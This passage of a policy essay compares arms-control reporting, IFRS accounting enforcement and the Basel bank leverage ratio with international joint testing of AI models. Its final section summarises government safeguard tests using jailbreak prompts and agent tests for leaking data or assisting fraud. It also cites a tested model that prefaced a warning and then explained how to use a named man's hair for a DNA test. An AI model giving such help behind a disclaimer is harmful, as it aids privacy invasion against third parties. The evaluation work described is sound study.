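Soviet attitudes to publishing figures also changed. In July 1988 the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, told his Pact colleagues that their data had to be accurate. According to the *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting* (1988), he believed the West already knew the true figures to within about 10,000 men and 1,000 tanks and would expose any lie. Five years earlier, American intelligence had doubted it could promptly detect even several tens of thousands of extra soldiers. Yazov may well have overestimated Western intelligence, but his belief gave him a good reason to report accurate figures.

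The first agreement to reflect the new Soviet policy came from a conference in Stockholm in September 1986. Thirty-five governments, including neutral ones, promised to give advance notice of large military exercises, exchange yearly calendars of them and invite observers. They also accepted a small number of inspections that they could not refuse. The agreement did not limit forces or require governments to state the size of their armies. Concealing a large exercise was risky because thousands of moving troops are hard to hide. East Germany's defence minister reported in *Letter, Heinz Kessler to Comrade Erich Honecker* (1987) that the Pact's ministers had discussed how to train their armies in light of the agreement.

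Binding limits followed four years after Stockholm, the order that supporters of starting with reporting would expect. Stockholm gave Soviet officers practice in receiving foreign observers and inspectors, which probably made the 1990 treaty's inspections easier to accept. But Gorbachev's change of policy could explain both agreements, and the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles had given much more experience of inspection. Stockholm also did not revive the old troop talks, which continued without result until the new negotiations replaced them.

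## International accounting standards: common rules, unequal enforcement

NATO and the Warsaw Pact negotiated for sixteen years without agreeing on how many soldiers were in central Europe. Governments have had far more success with common rules for measuring companies' finances. More than 140 countries and territories require International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the IFRS Foundation, a private body that oversees the writing of the standards.

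Accounting standards specify how a company measures its profit, assets and debts, and what it must disclose about them, so that an investor can compare a French carmaker with a Korean one. They do not restrict how the company runs its business. It may borrow recklessly and lose money every year and still comply, as long as its accounts show this. Others, such as lenders, can use the reported figures to set limits, for example by forbidding a company to let its debts exceed three times its yearly profit, but those limits are not part of the standards.

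### From a private committee to European law

Professional accountancy bodies founded the International Accounting Standards Committee in 1973 to reduce the differences between national rules. The committee could not make any company follow its standards. Some multinationals, mainly European, adopted them voluntarily in the 1990s to raise money abroad.

In 2000 the international association of securities regulators recommended that its members let multinational companies selling shares across borders use 30 of the committee's standards. Regulators could still ask for extra information, such as a reconciliation with local rules. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) replaced the committee in 2001, and the next year the European Union passed a regulation requiring most listed companies to use the standards from 2005. In *IFRS*, a review of the research, Becker, Bischof and Daske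 (2021) emphasise that the standards spread because governments imposed them, not because companies weighed the costs and chose them. European legislators preferred the standards to the American rules partly because they thought the standards were more flexible.

The United States accepts filings under the international standards from foreign companies but has never accepted them from American ones. In 2002 the IASB and its American counterpart agreed to bring their rules together, but they no longer have a programme to do so. In 2007 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, stopped requiring foreign companies to reconcile their accounts with American rules if they used the international standards. The SEC kept the requirement for companies that used any other version, which gave companies a reason to resist local variants. China and India use national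 standards modelled on the international ones, and Japan lets companies choose. The number of adopters has hardly changed since the IFRS Foundation's *Who uses IFRS Standards* (2018) counted 144.

Even the 2007 concession may not last. Thomson Reuters' *SEC May Reconsider Foreign Companies' Use of Global Accounting Standards in US* reports that in September 2025 SEC chairman Paul Atkins threatened to review it if the IASB did not receive "full, stable funding". The board relies heavily on voluntary contributions. The four largest accounting firms supplied 23 percent of the IFRS Foundation's budget in 2009 and about 13 percent in 2019, according to Becker and colleagues.

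### One building, two profits

Common rules do not always produce a single answer. The international standards give a company two ways to account for a building it owns to rent out. It can record what it paid and deduct part of that each year as the building wears out, or it can record the building's *fair value*, roughly what a buyer would pay today, and count any change in that value as profit or loss.

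Suppose a company buys an office block for $10 million, expects it to last 40 years and collects $600,000 a year in rent after expenses. This example ignores land and taxes. The building's market value rises to $10.8 million by the end of the first year and falls to $9.5 million by the end of the second.

| | Cost method | Fair value method |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1: rent | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Year 1: change in the building's recorded value | −$250,000 | +$800,000 |
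| **Year 1: profit** | **$350,000** | **$1,400,000** |
| Year 2: rent | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Year 2: change in the building's recorded value | −$250,000 | −$1,300,000 |
| **Year 2: profit or loss** | **$350,000** | **−$700,000** |
| Two years together | $700,000 | $700,000 |

The same building and tenants produce a steady profit under one method, but a boom and a slump under the other. I chose the numbers so that the two-year totals are equal, but an investor who saw only the first year would think one company was four times as profitable as the other. The standards reduce this danger by requiring a company that uses the cost method to disclose the fair value in its notes, so an investor who reads them can redo the calculation.

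### Changing the rule in 2008

Market prices collapsed in the autumn of 2008, and the choice between recording bonds and loans at cost or at fair value became a matter of survival for some banks. A bank that recorded its bonds at fair value had to report the fall in their price as a loss, which reduced the capital it could count towards regulators' requirements.

In early October the European Commission demanded that the IASB let banks move such assets out of the fair value category, threatening to remove the relevant passages from the version of the standard that applied in Europe if the board refused. The board's chairman, David Tweedie, later described this to a parliamentary committee as "a blunt threat to blow the organisation away". The IASB gave in within days, suspending its own procedures, which required at least 30 days for public comment. When Becker and colleagues wrote, this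 was the only time it had done so.

The amendment also allowed banks to backdate the change to 1 July. Under the old rule, a bank with bonds worth $95 million on that date and $70 million at the end of September would have reported a loss of $25 million for the quarter. Under the new rule, it could treat $95 million as the cost of the bonds and, unless it had evidence that the borrowers would fail to pay, report no loss, even though the bonds were still worth only $70 million.

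There was a reasonable argument for the change. In a panic, a bond may sell for much less than its holder will eventually collect, and American rules already let banks reclassify assets in rare circumstances. But supporters could have defended that argument during a month of public comment. The Commission wanted the change before banks published their quarterly results, and the haste is good evidence that it cared more about those results than about the merits of the rule.

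The threat was credible because the European Union had exempted companies from parts of the same standard in 2004, after French banks enlisted President Jacques Chirac to oppose them. Fewer than two dozen banks, out of some 8,000 listed companies, have used that exemption. It mattered much more as a precedent, because it showed the IASB that a large adopter was willing to write its own version. China has also obtained changes, though through ordinary lobbying. Becker and colleagues describe how the board partly exempted state-controlled companies from disclosing their dealings with related parties.

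Governments can also leave a rule unchanged and enforce it leniently, which attracts less attention. Italian banks recorded gains of 5 billion euros on their shares in the central bank as profit, although the standard required them to put such gains in a reserve. Local political interests influenced the national regulator's view of this treatment, and both the European markets authority and the IFRS committee that interprets the standards declined to give guidance. In Spain, the government instead pushed banks to report larger losses than the standards required so that they would qualify for European rescue money, and in one case neither the auditors nor the regulators objected. Becker and colleagues conclude that politicians use lenient enforcement more readily than open pressure on standard setters.

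### Did the common rules help investors?

Researchers have tried to measure the benefit through *liquidity*, which is how easily and cheaply a share can be traded. A dealer might buy a share at $99.50 and sell it at $100.50. The $1 spread protects the dealer against customers who know something he does not. If better accounts leave fewer secrets, spreads should narrow.

*Mandatory IFRS Reporting Around the World* (Daske, Hail and colleagues, 2008) examined more than 3,100 companies in 26 countries that had to adopt the standards, comparing them from 2001 to 2005 with companies that did not yet have to. On average, bid-ask spreads fell by 0.12 percentage points, or about 6 percent, and two other measures of liquidity improved by 3 to 4 percent. But the benefits appeared only in countries where legal enforcement was strong and companies had reasons to be open.

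Companies that had voluntarily adopted the standards years earlier also gained when the standards became compulsory, and they gained more than the companies that were forced to switch, even though their own accounting rules had hardly changed. Daske and colleagues found no statistical support for the idea that these companies may have benefited because investors could now compare them with other companies. The other obvious explanation was that several governments had toughened enforcement at the same time, and Daske and colleagues warned against attributing the gains solely, or even primarily, to the new standards.

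More studies of the same kind would not have settled the question. Leuz (2015), a co-author of the 2008 paper, later told a forum for doctoral students that "piling up" research does not really work here. Most European countries adopted the standards in the same year, 2005, and the European Union was introducing new laws on insider trading, takeovers and share offerings around the same time. A study that only compares Europe before and after 2005 cannot separate the effects of the standards from those of the new laws.

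Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, separated some of them. The European regulation required governments to ensure compliance but did not specify how. Five countries substantially changed their enforcement when the standards took effect: Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway (which follows EU securities law but is not an EU member) and Britain. For example, they set up new agencies or began checking companies' accounts without waiting for a complaint. Other countries changed little, or made changes later. Christensen and colleagues identified the changes by surveying regulators and technical experts at the accounting firm PwC. They then followed companies in as many as 35 countries that had adopted the standards and 21 that had not, using 613,752 quarterly observations from 2001 to 2009.

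| Companies | New accounting rules? | Tougher enforcement? | Liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required to switch, in the five countries | Yes | Yes, at the same time | Rose by 18 to 23 percent |
| Already using the standards, in countries that toughened enforcement | Hardly any change | Yes | Rose |
| Rest of the European Union | Yes | Not at the same time | No clear change |
| Adopting countries outside Europe | Yes | Not at the same time | No clear change |
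| Sweden, Hong Kong and Turkey | Yes, earlier | Yes, later | Rose after enforcement changed |
| Japan | No | Yes | Rose |

Lower trading costs in the five countries were worth an average of between $350,000 and $1.5 million a year per company. Neither the European laws on other subjects nor the general quality of a country's institutions explained this gain. Countries that had good regulators but did not change their enforcement saw little or no benefit. I find it especially persuasive that national rules in Britain, the Netherlands and Norway were already close to the international standards, so the switch there cannot have given investors much new information.

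Christensen and colleagues acknowledged limits to their study. Deciding what counts as a substantial change in enforcement takes judgement, and a government that toughens enforcement may also improve other things, such as the regulation of auditors. They concluded that the new standards were unlikely to be an important cause of the gains, but did not claim that enforcement was the whole cause.

Barth, a former member of the IASB, and Israeli read the same evidence differently in *Disentangling Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement* (2013). They argued that the standards and the enforcement both helped, that the largest benefits came from combining them, and that investors needed both. The Japanese result is a difficulty for their argument because liquidity rose there without the international standards. But Japan had well-developed national rules for its regulators to enforce.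 Its experience suggests that these particular standards were not necessary, and it does not show what enforcement would achieve without any agreed rules.

*A missing link* (Hitz, Lehmann and Kaumanns, 2017) later found evidence that some companies left regulated stock exchanges to escape the standards. Such departures can lower the average spread even if nobody's shares become cheaper to trade. Suppose that four companies have spreads of 1 percent and a fifth has a spread of 6 percent, for an average of 2 percent. If the fifth leaves, the average falls to 1 percent. The paper confirmed that the gains were concentrated in countries that changed enforcement along with the standards, but found that these departures explained part of the apparent improvement.

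On balance, Christensen and colleagues seem right to me about the switch from one set of developed rules to another. But this doesn't mean that agreed measures are worthless. Every country in the study already had accounting rules when it adopted the new ones. Governments agreeing on a first common measure of something would be starting from much less, and might gain more.

### What rival governments could supply

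A company's accounts are believable because other people check them and false reporting can be punished. Outside auditors test the records against evidence the company doesn't control, for instance by asking the bank to confirm a balance. Regulators re-examine some accounts and can order corrections. Directors who publish false figures may face fines, lawsuits or prison. Investors and lenders also have reason to check the figures, because they risk their own money on them.

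The IFRS Foundation writes rules that national authorities can enforce, but it has no power to punish a company that claims to follow them and doesn't. The authorities differ greatly in staff, money and independence from politicians, and their strictness can change. Umesh (2026), in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*, reported that in September 2026 American accounting firms were trying to protect more than $400 million in fees that they could lose if the SEC relaxed audit rules dating from the collapse of the energy company Enron. The firms' interest in the fees is a reason to treat their defence of the rules with some suspicion, but it does not make the rules useless.

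Of these, auditors are the easiest for two rival governments to provide for each other. The New START inspectors did much the same job when they checked a missile against the list the host government had just given them. But they could do this only while that government let them in, which put them in the weak position of an auditor whom the client can dismiss at any moment.

A common regulator is much harder, since neither government would accept an authority above it. Each could instead police its own companies and report the results, but the other would have to trust a foreign regulator to be strict with companies that the regulator's own government may regard as national assets. Even in the United States, whose enforcement is well regarded, Becker and colleagues cite research showing that companies with political connections are less likely to face SEC action and receive milder penalties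 when they do. Liability has the same weakness, because a court can punish a company for lying to a foreign government only if the court's own government allows the case.

AI agreements have no real equivalent of investors. A rival government also acts on the figures it receives, but it may exploit a weakness they reveal, whereas an investor who reads bad news sells his shares. Coe and Vaynman described this danger, which gives an honest reporter a reason to stop reporting.

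The nearest thing to a test is a dispute between the United States and China over inspecting auditors. American law requires a public board to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities prevented full inspections of firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing sovereignty and the protection of state secrets. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would ban trading in a company's shares if the board could not inspect its auditor for three consecutive years, and it later shortened the period to two. The two countries' regulators signed an agreement in August 2022, and that December the board announced that it had gained full access for the first time.

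China accepted foreign inspection of sensitive papers at a time when relations were poor, because its companies wanted American investors' money and the US government could cut off their access to it. Governments that agreed to exchange figures would face no such penalty for failing to report unless they tied the exchange to something each side wanted and the other could withhold.

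## The bank leverage ratio: a measure with a date set for the limit

Accounting standards do not limit how much a bank may borrow, so bank regulators set that limit separately. In 2010 they agreed on a new measure, the leverage ratio, and published a timetable that began with confidential monitoring in 2011 and was to end with a binding minimum in 2018. Of the earlier cases, this one comes closest to a reporting-first sequence with a trigger.

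### Why banks must hold capital

A bank pays for its loans and bonds partly with money it owes to depositors and other lenders, and partly with its shareholders' money, which is called its *capital*. Suppose a bank has $100 of loans, $95 of deposits and $5 of capital. If borrowers fail to repay $4, the shareholders lose most of their investment but the depositors are safe. If borrowers fail to repay $6, the bank cannot pay everyone back, and the government may have to choose between rescuing it and risking a panic. Governments set a minimum level of capital because shareholders often prefer to keep it low. Shareholders receive the profits in good years, but others bear part of the loss in a very bad one.

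A country that sets a high minimum for bank capital on its own may put its banks at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors from the main financial centres, agreed on a common measure and a minimum at the same time. By the end of 1992 a bank's capital had to equal at least 8 percent of its *risk-weighted assets*. A loan to a company counted in full, a mortgage at half its value and a rich country's government debt at zero. The Committee could hardly have agreed on the measure first and left the limit for later, because the weights helped determine how much capital a bank needed. Halving the weight on mortgages halves the capital a bank needs for them, just as halving the minimum would.

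In 2004 a second accord, Basel II, let large banks estimate many of these weights with their own models. The Committee later tested how far the models agreed by giving 32 major banks a hypothetical portfolio of the same borrowers, much as several institutes might test the same AI model. The Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) found that the banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but disagreed about how likely each borrower was to default and how much they would lose if it did. These differences could move an outlier's capital ratio up to two percentage points above or below a 10 percent benchmark, so two banks with the same loans and the same capital could report 8 percent and 12 percent, although most banks were closer together.

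The banks disagreed most about lending to governments and least about lending to companies. Governments seldom default, so the banks had little data to estimate losses. The same problem affects any measurement of the risk of rare disasters. The Committee also found that most of the variation in banks' average risk weights came from real differences in what they owned, so the models were imprecise but not useless.

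### A ratio without risk weights

The leverage ratio leaves out the risk weights:

leverage ratio = Tier 1 capital ÷ total exposure

Tier 1 capital is mostly shareholders' money and profits the bank has kept. Total exposure is roughly everything the bank owns, plus allowances for derivatives and for promises such as unused credit lines. The Basel Committee introduced the ratio in *Basel III*, its agreement of December 2010, citing the many banks that had borrowed excessively before the 2008 financial crisis while reporting strong risk-weighted ratios.

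An imaginary bank with $25 billion of Tier 1 capital shows how this can happen. The amounts are in billions of dollars.

| What the bank has | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted assets | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 400 | 0% | 0 | 400 |
| Mortgages | 500 | 20% | 100 | 500 |
| Loans to companies | 100 | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| Unused credit lines, counted at half | 100 | 100% | 50 | 50 |
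| Total | | | 250 | 1,050 |

The bank's risk-weighted ratio is 25 ÷ 250, or 10 percent. Basel III requires 6 percent, or 8.5 percent with the standard buffer, so the bank passes comfortably. Its leverage ratio is 25 ÷ 1,050, or 2.4 percent, which is below the 3 percent minimum. A fall of 2.5 percent in the value of its bonds and loans would wipe out its capital. To pass, it must raise another $6.5 billion or reduce its exposure by about $217 billion.

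The leverage ratio has the opposite weakness. It treats a government bond and a loan to a struggling casino alike, so a bank at the limit can replace the bond with the loan without needing more capital. The Committee therefore kept the risk-weighted rules and intended the leverage ratio as a backstop to them.

### Seven years' notice

The timetable in the 2010 agreement had four stages:

| From 1 January | What would happen |
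|---|---|
| 2011 | Supervisors monitor banks' figures and develop a common form |
| 2013 | Banks calculate the ratio while the Committee tests a minimum of 3 percent |
| 2015 | Banks publish the ratio and its components |
| 2018 | The minimum becomes binding |

The last stage was less automatic than the table suggests. The text presented the 2018 requirement as an aim ("with a view to"), to follow "appropriate review and calibration". But regulators and banks treated the date as real. In *Basel Committee publishes final definition of leverage ratio*, Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, described publication as a first step towards the minimum.

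Banks that expected a limit had a strong reason to argue about the definition. In June 2013 the Committee proposed a strict definition. Mondaq's *Basel III Framework* reports substantial opposition, particularly from banks that traded securities and derivatives, some of which feared having to raise billions in new capital. The Committee eased the definition the following January. Suppose one bank has lent another $10 billion against bonds and borrowed $9 billion from it in the same way. Under the June proposal, the first bank had to count the full $10 billion. Under the final version, it could count roughly $1 billion if both loans fell due on the same day and the contract let the two banks settle the difference.

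The Basel Committee's *Basel III leverage ratio framework and disclosure requirements* (2014) also reduced the weight of unused credit lines. The 2010 definition had counted most of them in full, but the new one counted them at 20 or 50 percent, depending on how long they ran. This change alone would raise the imaginary bank's ratio from 2.3 to 2.4 percent without any new capital. Some other changes lowered the ratio. For example, a bank that had sold insurance against a borrower's default now had to count roughly the whole amount insured.

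The Basel Committee (2014) said it had considered the comments and analysed bank data before making the changes. Some of the changes were sensible, since two debts that cancel out on the same day pose little danger. But the headline minimum stayed at 3 percent while the definition became more lenient than the June proposal, and few people outside banking would have noticed.

Banks' leverage ratios rose well before the limit applied. A Basel Committee impact study published in December 2010 put the average for large international banks at 2.8 percent at the end of 2009, below the proposed minimum. By mid-2015 the average was about 5 percent. The changes in definition make these figures hard to compare, but the Committee's *Basel III Monitoring Report* (2026) found that the highest-quality capital of large international banks grew by 152 percent between mid-2011 and mid-2025. The leverage ratio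 does not explain all of this growth, because Basel III also raised the risk-weighted requirements in the same years, and investors who had just lived through 2008 probably wanted safer banks.

### Two days of good behaviour

The 2014 text also let banks publish the ratio for the last day of the quarter, whereas in 2010 the Committee had wanted them to average three monthly figures each quarter. This caused trouble later, because banks could look safer by shrinking their balance sheets for a few days.

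The easiest thing to shrink is a *repo*, in which a bank sells a bond for cash and promises to buy it back, often the next day or week. This is a loan secured on the bond, and the cash adds to the bank's exposure. Suppose a bank has $30 billion of capital and $1,050 billion of exposure, a ratio of 2.86 percent. If it lets $60 billion of repos lapse for the last two days of a 90-day quarter, it can report 3.03 percent, although its average ratio for the quarter is still 2.86 percent.

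Banks did this on a large scale, and had done so before Basel III. Munyan's *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (2015) found that non-American banks with low capital withdrew an average of $170 billion from one part of the American repo market before each quarter-end and returned as soon as the next quarter began. *How Has Monetary and Regulatory Policy Affected Trading Relationships* traces such "window dressing" to the 1800s, but adds that uneven adoption of Basel III gave foreign dealers another reason to do it. *Regulatory Incentives and Quarter-End Dynamics in the Repo Market* explains that banks from the euro area, Switzerland and Japan reported a snapshot, while American and British banks mostly reported daily averages.

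The best evidence on motive comes from *Window dressing of regulatory metrics*, by Bassi, Behn and colleagues, which uses confidential records of individual repos by 36 large euro area banks from September 2016 to June 2021. The banks cut the repos on their balance sheets by about 12.5 percent (€66 billion) before quarter-ends and by up to 25 percent (€132 billion) before year-ends. They began to cut each type of repo when a new one would still have been on their books on the reporting date: two-week repos ten or eleven trading days before that date, one-week repos five or six days before, and overnight repos only in the last two days.

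Bassi and colleagues do not think lenders were the ones who withdrew, because the interest rate on repos fell along with the volume, which suggests that the banks wanted to borrow less. Banks with leverage ratios in the lower half of the sample cut their borrowing much more than the rest, while a weak risk-weighted ratio made no difference. The largest banks had another reason to cut at year-end, because regulators used year-end figures to decide how much extra capital those banks needed.

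Nearly all of this happened before the European Union made the 3 percent minimum legally binding in June 2021. Publication and the prospect of a limit were apparently enough to change banks' behavior, but part of the change lasted only while the ratio was being measured for reporting.

In its *Statement on leverage ratio window-dressing behaviour* (October 2018), the Basel Committee called window dressing "unacceptable" and pointed out that banks had to meet the minimum at all times, not only on reporting days. The following year it decided that from January 2022 banks must also publish figures based on daily averages for repos and similar loans. It left derivatives and deposits at central banks for possible later action, according to a summary by Japan's Financial Services Agency (2019). Averages leave less room for window dressing, so they make the same minimum stricter. In *Repo Market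 Functioning*, Van Horen and Kotidis treated Britain's move to daily averaging as a tightening of the leverage ratio and found that the ratio affected how much repo business dealers did.

### National laws and the American loosening

The Basel Committee cannot make law, so its timetable depended on its members. American regulators adopted the 3 percent minimum in 2013, with public reporting from 2015 and compliance from 2018, and it took effect on time. The European Union's law of the same year required banks to report the ratio but left the minimum to later legislation. The Committee's 2018 date therefore did little more in Europe than set a time for negotiations, and the minimum took effect there three and a half years late.

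Countries have also adjusted the measure. Britain excluded deposits at the central bank from exposure and raised its minimum to 3.25 percent to compensate. During the market turmoil of 2020, American regulators excluded government bonds and deposits at the Federal Reserve. That exclusion expired on schedule in March 2021.

The largest recent change was to the extra requirements for the biggest US banks. Since 2018 these banks had needed a ratio of more than 5 percent to avoid restrictions on dividends and bonuses, and their main subsidiaries had needed 6 percent to count as well capitalised. The *Regulatory Capital Rule* (OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC, 2025) took effect in April 2026. It kept the 3 percent minimum but replaced the extra 2 percentage points with half of each bank's risk-based surcharge for systemic importance. A bank with a surcharge of 2 percent now needs a ratio of 4 percent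 instead of 5. The extra amount for subsidiaries cannot exceed 1 percentage point.

The regulators argued that the old requirement had become the main constraint on some banks and discouraged them from safe, low-profit business such as trading government bonds. This does follow from a measure that ignores risk. Opponents, including members of Congress and a trade group for small banks, replied that the banks would pay the freed capital to shareholders or take more risk with it. One commenter proposed raising the risk-weighted requirements instead, which would also have made the leverage ratio a backstop again. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) reports a staff estimate that the rule would lower the parent companies' total capital requirements by $13 billion. The reduction at their subsidiaries is much larger, although the parents' own requirements keep much of the money within each group.

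The United States had gone beyond the international standard and has now moved back towards it. In April 2026 the same agencies also lowered a separate American ratio for small banks from 9 to 8 percent, according to Orrick's *Prudential regulators finalize Community Bank Leverage Ratio modifications* (2026). Both changes loosened the requirements, but the agreed 3 percent minimum remains in place. Large international banks averaged 6.1 percent in mid-2025, with averages of 5.0 percent in Europe and 5.7 percent in the Americas.

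### Why the limit arrived

Supervisors could already examine a bank's books, order it to correct a false report and restrict its dividends. In the United States, Congress had required them to set leverage limits. The Basel agreement did not have to create any of this. The governments were limiting companies rather than themselves, and they had a selfish reason to be strict, because they would have to pay for the next rescue. The reports revealed little that another government could use in a conflict, so the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe hardly arose.

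Because of the financial crisis, few governments in 2010 wanted to defend highly indebted banks in public. The Committee used that moment to set a date for the limit, though public anger would probably have faded by then. Europe's delay suggests that legislators should enact the limit while they still want it, rather than only set a date. Other differences between the United States and Europe may have mattered too. For example, American banks had been subject to a simpler leverage limit since the 1980s, while the idea was new to most European banks.

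Knowing the number in advance also helped. Banks could spend seven years building capital from their profits, and by 2018 most had little reason to fight a minimum they already met. Downs and colleagues might call that minimum shallow, and a bank at 3 percent can still absorb only a small loss. But the average large bank was below 3 percent when the Committee proposed it, so the minimum did not simply match what banks were already doing.

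American and Canadian regulators had decades of experience with similar ratios, so the Committee could propose a plausible limit before it had collected any data under the new definition. Negotiators who are measuring something for the first time would have to choose a limit with much less evidence, or set only the date and decide the limit later. Deciding later would give every party a reason to wait and see whether it liked the figures.

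## Common tests for AI models

In the autumn of 2024, the American, British and Singaporean government AI institutes tested the same AI model on the same school arithmetic problems and got scores that differed by more than five percentage points. Similarly, when the Basel Committee showed 32 banks the same hypothetical loans, the banks disagreed about how risky the loans were.

They were preparing for the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, held in San Francisco that November. The network has ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and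 evaluations driven forward*, the UK government attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

The network runs joint tests and publishes nonbinding advice, but it has no power to limit AI. Its American member, part of the US standards agency NIST, does not treat it as a way to cooperate with China. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says one aim of American participation is to "counter authoritarian influence". The network's record therefore shows how far friendly governments can agree on measurement, and rivals would probably find every step harder.

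### Three joint tests

For the first exercise, the three institutes chose Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, published these scores, in percent:

| Institute | School arithmetic | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
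| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

In arithmetic, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. They exchanged code, read the model's answers together, and traced the gap in their results to how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text it let the model write. If a program cuts the model off before it reaches the answer, correct reasoning counts as a failure.

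The reading comprehension scores differed because the institutes gave the model different instructions. Singapore and Britain used basic ones, while the Americans asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining their instructions for this test. Each institute correctly measured what the model did under its own conditions, so debugging would not have brought the scores together. The institutes would have had to agree on how much effort to put into improving the model's performance.

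The second exercise, in February 2025, tested safeguards, the protections developers build into models against harmful requests. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine members gave two more downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. On average, human graders judged 85 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 74 percent of the other's. The safeguards were slightly weaker in most languages than in English, and weakest against jailbreaks.

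A third AI model graded the same answers and disagreed with the human graders in 18.9 percent of cases in Japanese, 15 percent in Telugu and 10.6 percent in Mandarin. Usually the answer had opened with a warning and then helped anyway. One prompt asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model being tested explained that the hair needed its root and proper storage, and suggested consulting a lawyer. The AI grader accepted this because of the warning, while the human grader thought the details encouraged the user to go ahead. Two careful people might also disagree about that answer, and no measurement could settle their disagreement.

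Grading also depends on which country's laws apply. Canada's team translated the Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but graded the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, some of the prompts no longer tested for misuse. American and Chinese graders would have much more to disagree about.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. According to *International joint testing exercise*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the members used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to see whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist fraud. The two models passed about 57 and 35 percent of the tasks in their best languages. Two AI graders disagreed with the human graders in roughly 23 and 28 percent of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient.

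A separate part of the exercise tested hacking skills. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) names its AI Office as one of the three members that ran these tests. They began with identical settings and then changed them one at a time. Letting the agents process twice as much text made almost no difference. The agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed. A more capable agent could have worked around the faults, so UK AISI warned that the scores might be too low.

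Nine of the network's ten members took part in each of the last two exercises. The United States took part in neither, although it stayed in the network and hosted its December 2025 meeting.

### The 2026 guidance

The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It builds on a NIST draft, AI 800-2, and addresses outside evaluators who use existing tests with automatic grading.

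The network advises evaluators to begin by writing down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. "Scientific ability" is too vague to test, but "the ability to answer graduate-level science questions" is specific enough. Evaluators should then check whether their test measures that ability. A multiple-choice test is easy for a computer to mark, but that is a poor reason to choose it if they want to know whether a model can plan an experiment.

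To make results comparable, the network says all evaluators should grade answers with the same marking scheme. Their prompts and settings may differ, because a prompt that suits one model may confuse another and hide what it can do. An evaluator who wants to compare prompts should hold the settings constant, while one who wants to know the most a model can do should adapt the settings to it. Although this is sensible advice for a laboratory, two governments could both follow it and get different scores for the same model.

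The most exact rules concern elicitation, which NIST calls performance optimisation. Evaluators should divide their questions into three sets. With 500 questions, they might use five to get a feel for the model, 370 to refine their prompts and the last 125 for the score they report. If they tried fifty prompts on those last 125 and kept the best result, part of the improvement would be luck. Holding questions back makes the final test short, and with 125 questions a score of 70 percent has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The network calls the percentages behind this split a rule of thumb and suggests paying more attention to the number of questions.

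Evaluators should keep complete logs of the questions, the model's answers and the grader's marks. They should also record the model version, the settings and the company that ran it. Two companies can serve the same model with materially different abilities, for example because one runs a compressed version to save money.

The network's first document doesn't cover how to interpret results or how to test safeguards and agents. It also omits *propensity* tests, which estimate how likely a model is to behave in some way rather than whether it can, and human uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without a model's help. The document refers readers elsewhere for several of these subjects, but the omitted subjects include most of what a government worried about dangerous AI would want to know. The members have agreed most fully on the kind of test that gave them the least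 trouble in their joint exercises. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as the next priority.

### One model, two scores

The effect of the set-up has not faded as models have improved. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small computer games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, and people can solve all of the games. When the test launched in March 2026, leading models scored 0.2 or 0.3 percent, according to a leaderboard reposted on the forum Elektrine. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent in one set-up and 100 percent in another.

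In the standard set-up, which is the same for every company, the model keeps only its own notes from one move to the next. In the adapted set-up, the company's own software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it grows long.

Other models show similar gaps. This table combines Faisal's figures with a score for Claude Fable 5.2 from ARC Prize's results page:

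| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Suppose a treaty prohibited models that scored above 75 percent. Only Anthropic's model would break the limit in the standard set-up, but all three would in the adapted one, and OpenAI's would have the highest score instead of the second highest. Whether a country was over its ceiling under New START similarly depended on the rule for counting a bomber's weapons.

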